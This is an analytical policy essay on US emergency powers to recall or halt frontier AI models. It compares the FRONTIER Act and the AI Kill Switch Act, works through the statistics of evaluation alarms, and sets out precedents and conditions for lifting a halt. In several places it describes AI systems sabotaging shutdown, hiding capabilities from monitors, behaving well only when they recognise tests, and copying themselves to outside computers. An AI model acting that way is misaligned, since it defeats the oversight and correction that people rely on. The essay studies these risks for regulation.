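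### Two emergency powers before Congress

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This standard may be looser than Amodei's, though it sounds similar. The House bill text defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk, much like California's, covers any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. An existing risk could therefore qualify even if the disaster itself were not close. For example, a Secretary could argue that a model able to help with a billion-dollar cyberattack qualifies on the day its developer finishes training it. A court might insist on more urgency, though the bill sets no minimum probability or time limit.

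The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view, lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, see all the information behind the order, and get a decision within 30 days of applying. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

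Anthropic would have been better off under these rules in June. It would have received the government's evidence and a list of conditions for lifting the order. But a judge could have reviewed the order only on a constitutional claim, because the bill bars other review of provisional orders until a final order follows. The recall of Fable lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a department could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

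*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis for the recall. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not prevent another such recall. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and an official who gave that reason again could argue that the limit did not apply.

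The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a separate power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary could order a shutdown, or something milder, after any of these events:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
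- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any damage, so officials could act on a warning sign. The last is so broad that it could cover trivial misbehaviour, although the order would have to be proportionate.

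The bill has serious gaps. The event must already have happened, and outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, one released in June would be exempt until at least the following January, however dangerous it was. Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill requires it to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but only Congress could remove the exemption for testing.

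| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An event that has already happened |
| Behaviour during tests | Can count | Does not count |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| Access to a court | After a final order | At once, for up to 60 days after the order |
| Largest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

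Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so paying either fine might cost a company less than switching off its main product. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to 10 years in prison for wilfully violating an order, and executives would probably take that more seriously than a fine.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have emergency powers to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

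Neither bill provides for halting all frontier development. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to named models from one developer and later models derived from them. If every leading model had the same fault, the Secretary would have to issue and justify a separate order for each company.

### Company thresholds and if-then commitments

The companies have also set danger thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI called a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 people or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act. A model's ability to improve AI would be Critical if, for example, it led to a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that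 took in 2024, and the pace lasted several months. OpenAI said that if a model reached a Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also tied its precautions to capabilities. One threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The policy included the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

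Holden Karnofsky called such promises if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). (He later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife.) In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment, because sceptics expect never to have to keep it, and worried people get a response without having to win the whole argument in an emergency.

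The condition for a halt has to be met early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If developers need eight months to build the safeguards, the commitment has to take effect at 10 hours. A threshold of 40 hours would leave eight months of danger before the safeguards were ready.

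Anthropic's broken promise shows the main weakness of voluntary if-then commitments. A company that makes one while the condition is distant can drop it when the condition is close to being met. A statute would be harder to drop, and it could name the official who decides whether a model has met the condition.

### How much an alarm proves

Any such rule depends on tests that sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous. A test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and for 5 per cent of the safe ones. Of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those set off the alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 safe models. The chance that a model is dangerous, given an alarm, is therefore

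90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15 per cent

A halt that prevented all the damage would be worth its cost if the damage were more than 6.5 times that cost. If it prevented only half, perhaps because developers abroad carried on, the damage would have to be more than 13 times the cost.

Most alarms are false because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. If companies finished 20 frontier models a year, this test would raise about one false alarm a year, while a dangerous model would appear about once every five years. A government would soon lose public support if it stopped development at every alarm, but if it got used to ignoring alarms, it would probably ignore the real one too.

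A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 90 dangerous models that set off the first alarm, 81 would also set off the second, but only about 25 of the 495 safe ones would. A model that sets off both alarms therefore has a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, and halting it is worthwhile if the damage it would do if dangerous exceeds 1.3 times the cost of the halt. But requiring two alarms misses 19 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 10 per cent when one alarm is enough.

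When a single test suggests that a model is dangerous, the best response is often a short pause to test again. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $300 billion in damage, a long halt would cost $60 billion, and a one-month pause would cost $5 billion.

| Response to the first alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on | $46 billion |
| Begin the long halt | $60 billion |
| Pause, test again, and begin the long halt only if there is a second alarm | $20 billion |

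The pause costs least because it keeps the option of a long halt without imposing one that would probably be unnecessary. The 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would suit this purpose well. The calculation assumes that the model does no damage during the pause, so the order would have to cover internal use as well as release.

People who start with different beliefs will still read the same alarms differently.

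| Chance of danger before testing | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% | 85% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |

A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent can reasonably dismiss the first alarm as probably false, but not the third. Repeated independent tests could therefore bring the two sides much closer than weeks of debate did in Rosenberg's study, provided both sides accepted the tests beforehand.

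It is difficult to make two tests independent. If half of the first test's false alarms had a cause that would also mislead the second, the chance of danger after two alarms would be 24 per cent instead of 77. Two evaluators could easily share errors in this way if they used the same AI system to read transcripts or copied each other's test tasks. A regulator that wants an independent second opinion should pay for one that uses different methods.

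Missed alarms are a greater worry if models recognise tests. Suppose the test catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models because the rest behave well during testing. A clean result would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to only 0.8 per cent, whereas the original test would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. A government relying on the weaker test would learn almost nothing from its many clean results.

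### Waiting for evidence

In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, twenty researchers, including Narayanan and led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that policy should be based on evidence and should also help to produce it. They said governments should encourage tests before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

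*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, appeared in February 2025 in reply to earlier calls for evidence-based policy, and it criticizes how some people use that term. The paper accepts that evidence is irreplaceable but argues that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. Such a standard can also be used to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while they profited from the lack of regulation.

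Comparing AI companies to tobacco companies is fair as far as incentives go. AI companies hold most of the evidence on their unreleased models and lose money if a regulator restricts them. But doctors had strong statistical evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for the risk of human extinction from AI. A company that asks for better evidence of that risk may be stalling, but it may also be right that the evidence is weak.

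The two papers recommend much the same thing. Casper and his colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, mostly ways to find and study risks rather than restrict models. The dispute is mainly about what governments should do while the evidence is still coming in, and here Casper and his colleagues have the better argument. If a legislature demands evidence before it acts but will not require the tests that might produce it, it has in effect decided not to regulate.

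That still does not justify an immediate halt. The need for more evidence is a reason to require tests and reports, and to set a date by which officials must decide what the results mean. A deadline would answer the objection that gathering evidence is a way to stall, because a company could no longer gain by asking for another study.

### Three earlier halts

Governments and scientists have stopped dangerous work before, on very different evidence.

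| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned experiments that might be dangerous | Accidents in laboratories doing other work | Two similar crashes |
| Who decided | Leading scientists | The White House | Aviation regulators |
| Length | About 7 months | 38 months | 20 months in the United States |
| Cost | Delayed experiments | About 20 projects stopped, some of them later exempted | About $20 billion for Boeing |
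| Exit | Safety rules matched to the risk | Government review of each risky project | New software and pilot training |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Scientists generally complied, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. For some, they required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

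The feared harms did not appear, and the American government relaxed its rules within a few years. The halt may therefore have been a false alarm, but it did little damage because it covered a narrow class of experiments and few companies had money at stake. The scientists who called it also understood the work and had already planned the meeting that would end it. A halt to frontier AI would begin with only one of these advantages, technical expertise.

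The 2014 pause in funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, is a warning about both how halts start and how they end. The White House stopped new federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS deadlier or more contagious. Scientists had argued about such experiments for years, but the pause came after unrelated accidents, including the possible exposure of government laboratory staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The accidents were evidence that even good laboratories make mistakes, but they didn't show how likely an enhanced virus was to escape.

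Officials set no end date for the pause and took more than three years to agree on a review process. The pause applied only to federal money, so privately funded work could continue. The argument continued after the review, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of a regulator failing to halt flights after a warning. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second plane crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, but the FAA waited two days longer, until satellite data and wreckage showed that the crashes were similar.

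One crash could have had many causes. Two similar crashes within five months, in a new type of aircraft, were much stronger evidence of a shared fault, just as two independent alarms are stronger evidence than one in the calculation. The FAA could have grounded the plane after its own estimate and saved those 157 people. Waiting for a second crash at least didn't endanger everyone. The first serious failure of an AI system might be so large that regulators would have no chance to learn from a second.

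The grounding ended well because investigators identified the software that had pushed the planes' noses down, and engineers changed it and tested the change in flight. AI developers often cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to a particular cause, so it is much harder to define when a halt could safely end.

### Observations that should count

To justify a halt, evidence should suggest that a dangerous fault comes from the way companies build frontier models in general, and that they cannot repair it while development continues. Evidence that one model is dangerous is not enough, because a recall would deal with that.

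| Observation | Why it matters | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A trial shows that a model helps novices make a virus, and outsiders can bypass its safeguards | The danger is concrete, but it belongs to one model | Blocking or recalling that model |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it | The developer can no longer correct its mistakes | An emergency order, and urgent tests of similar models |
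| Evaluators prove that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Clean results for similar models lose most of their value | A pause in training stronger models until better tests exist |
| AI systems build stronger successors faster than people can check the work | Evidence of danger may arrive too late to use | A slowdown, or a halt if checking cannot catch up |
| The same serious fault appears at several developers and returns after repairs | The fault probably lies in the method | A halt to frontier training |

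Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators have already reported weaker versions of some of these observations, so it matters whether an agent evades a block on a website or survives a shutdown, and whether a model sometimes suspects a test or reliably hides its behaviour.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses less selective criteria. Crowell & Moring reports that its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Ordinary software already speeds up research, and AI agents broke into secured systems in July. The ability to resist shutdown is a much better trigger for a halt, particularly if independent testers can reproduce it.

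Companies hold much of the evidence about AI systems that build their successors, and governments cannot yet see it. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of such work. These requirements would be useful whether or not a halt became necessary. Representative Ro Khanna plans a stronger bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.

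Some observations would count against a halt:

- Stronger models misbehave less often than weaker ones, including in tests that evaluators have good reason to think the models cannot recognise.
- Developers trace serious faults to particular causes, and the repairs still work in the next generation.
- A method of examining a model's internal workings correctly predicts how it will behave in situations its developers have not tried.
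- Outside investigators repeatedly find that agents stay within their limits when companies leave them running for weeks.

A year without a serious incident would be weaker evidence than any of these. If serious incidents happened once every two years on average, a given year would still have about a 60 per cent chance of passing without one. A year without incidents would also be uninformative if companies had stopped looking for them.

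Evidence about how much harm a halt would prevent also matters. If Chinese developers had caught up with American ones, an American halt would prevent less harm, so Congress would need stronger evidence of danger. If both governments had agreed on inspections, weaker evidence of danger would be enough.

### Conditions for ending a halt

A law that permits a halt should specify in advance how the halt ends. The FRONTIER Act does this for single models by requiring every order to include the conditions for lifting it.

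The conditions for ending a halt should depend on why it began. If further tests show that the alarm was false, the halt should end immediately, and the government should publish the mistake so that evaluators can improve the test. If developers find a fault, they should explain its cause to outside experts, repair it, and show that the repair works on a model at least as capable as the one that failed. If no existing test can be trusted, development should stay paused until someone has a better one, because repairing one model would prove little.

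The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much testing is enough to lift a halt. After two alarms, the chance of danger is 77 per cent. One clean result from another independent test of the same quality lowers it to 26 per cent, a second to 3.5 per cent and a third to 0.4 per cent, which is below the example's starting figure of 1 per cent. But if the clean results come from tests that catch only 20 per cent of dangerous models, three of them lower the chance from 77 per cent to about 66, which would not give a government good reason to lift the halt.

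The order should also expire unless officials renew it with current evidence, as final orders would under the FRONTIER Act. If a halt covers the whole industry, Congress should probably vote on any renewal beyond the first few months, because the cost would be too great for one Secretary to make the decision alone. A deadlocked Congress might let the halt lapse before the fault is fixed, so the law could keep emergency powers over individual models in force afterwards.

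Development should resume in stages, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities. Developers could begin with a model only slightly more capable than existing ones, keep it off the internet, and let outside evaluators examine it before training the next one. If the original fault returned, officials would find it in a system that people could still switch off.
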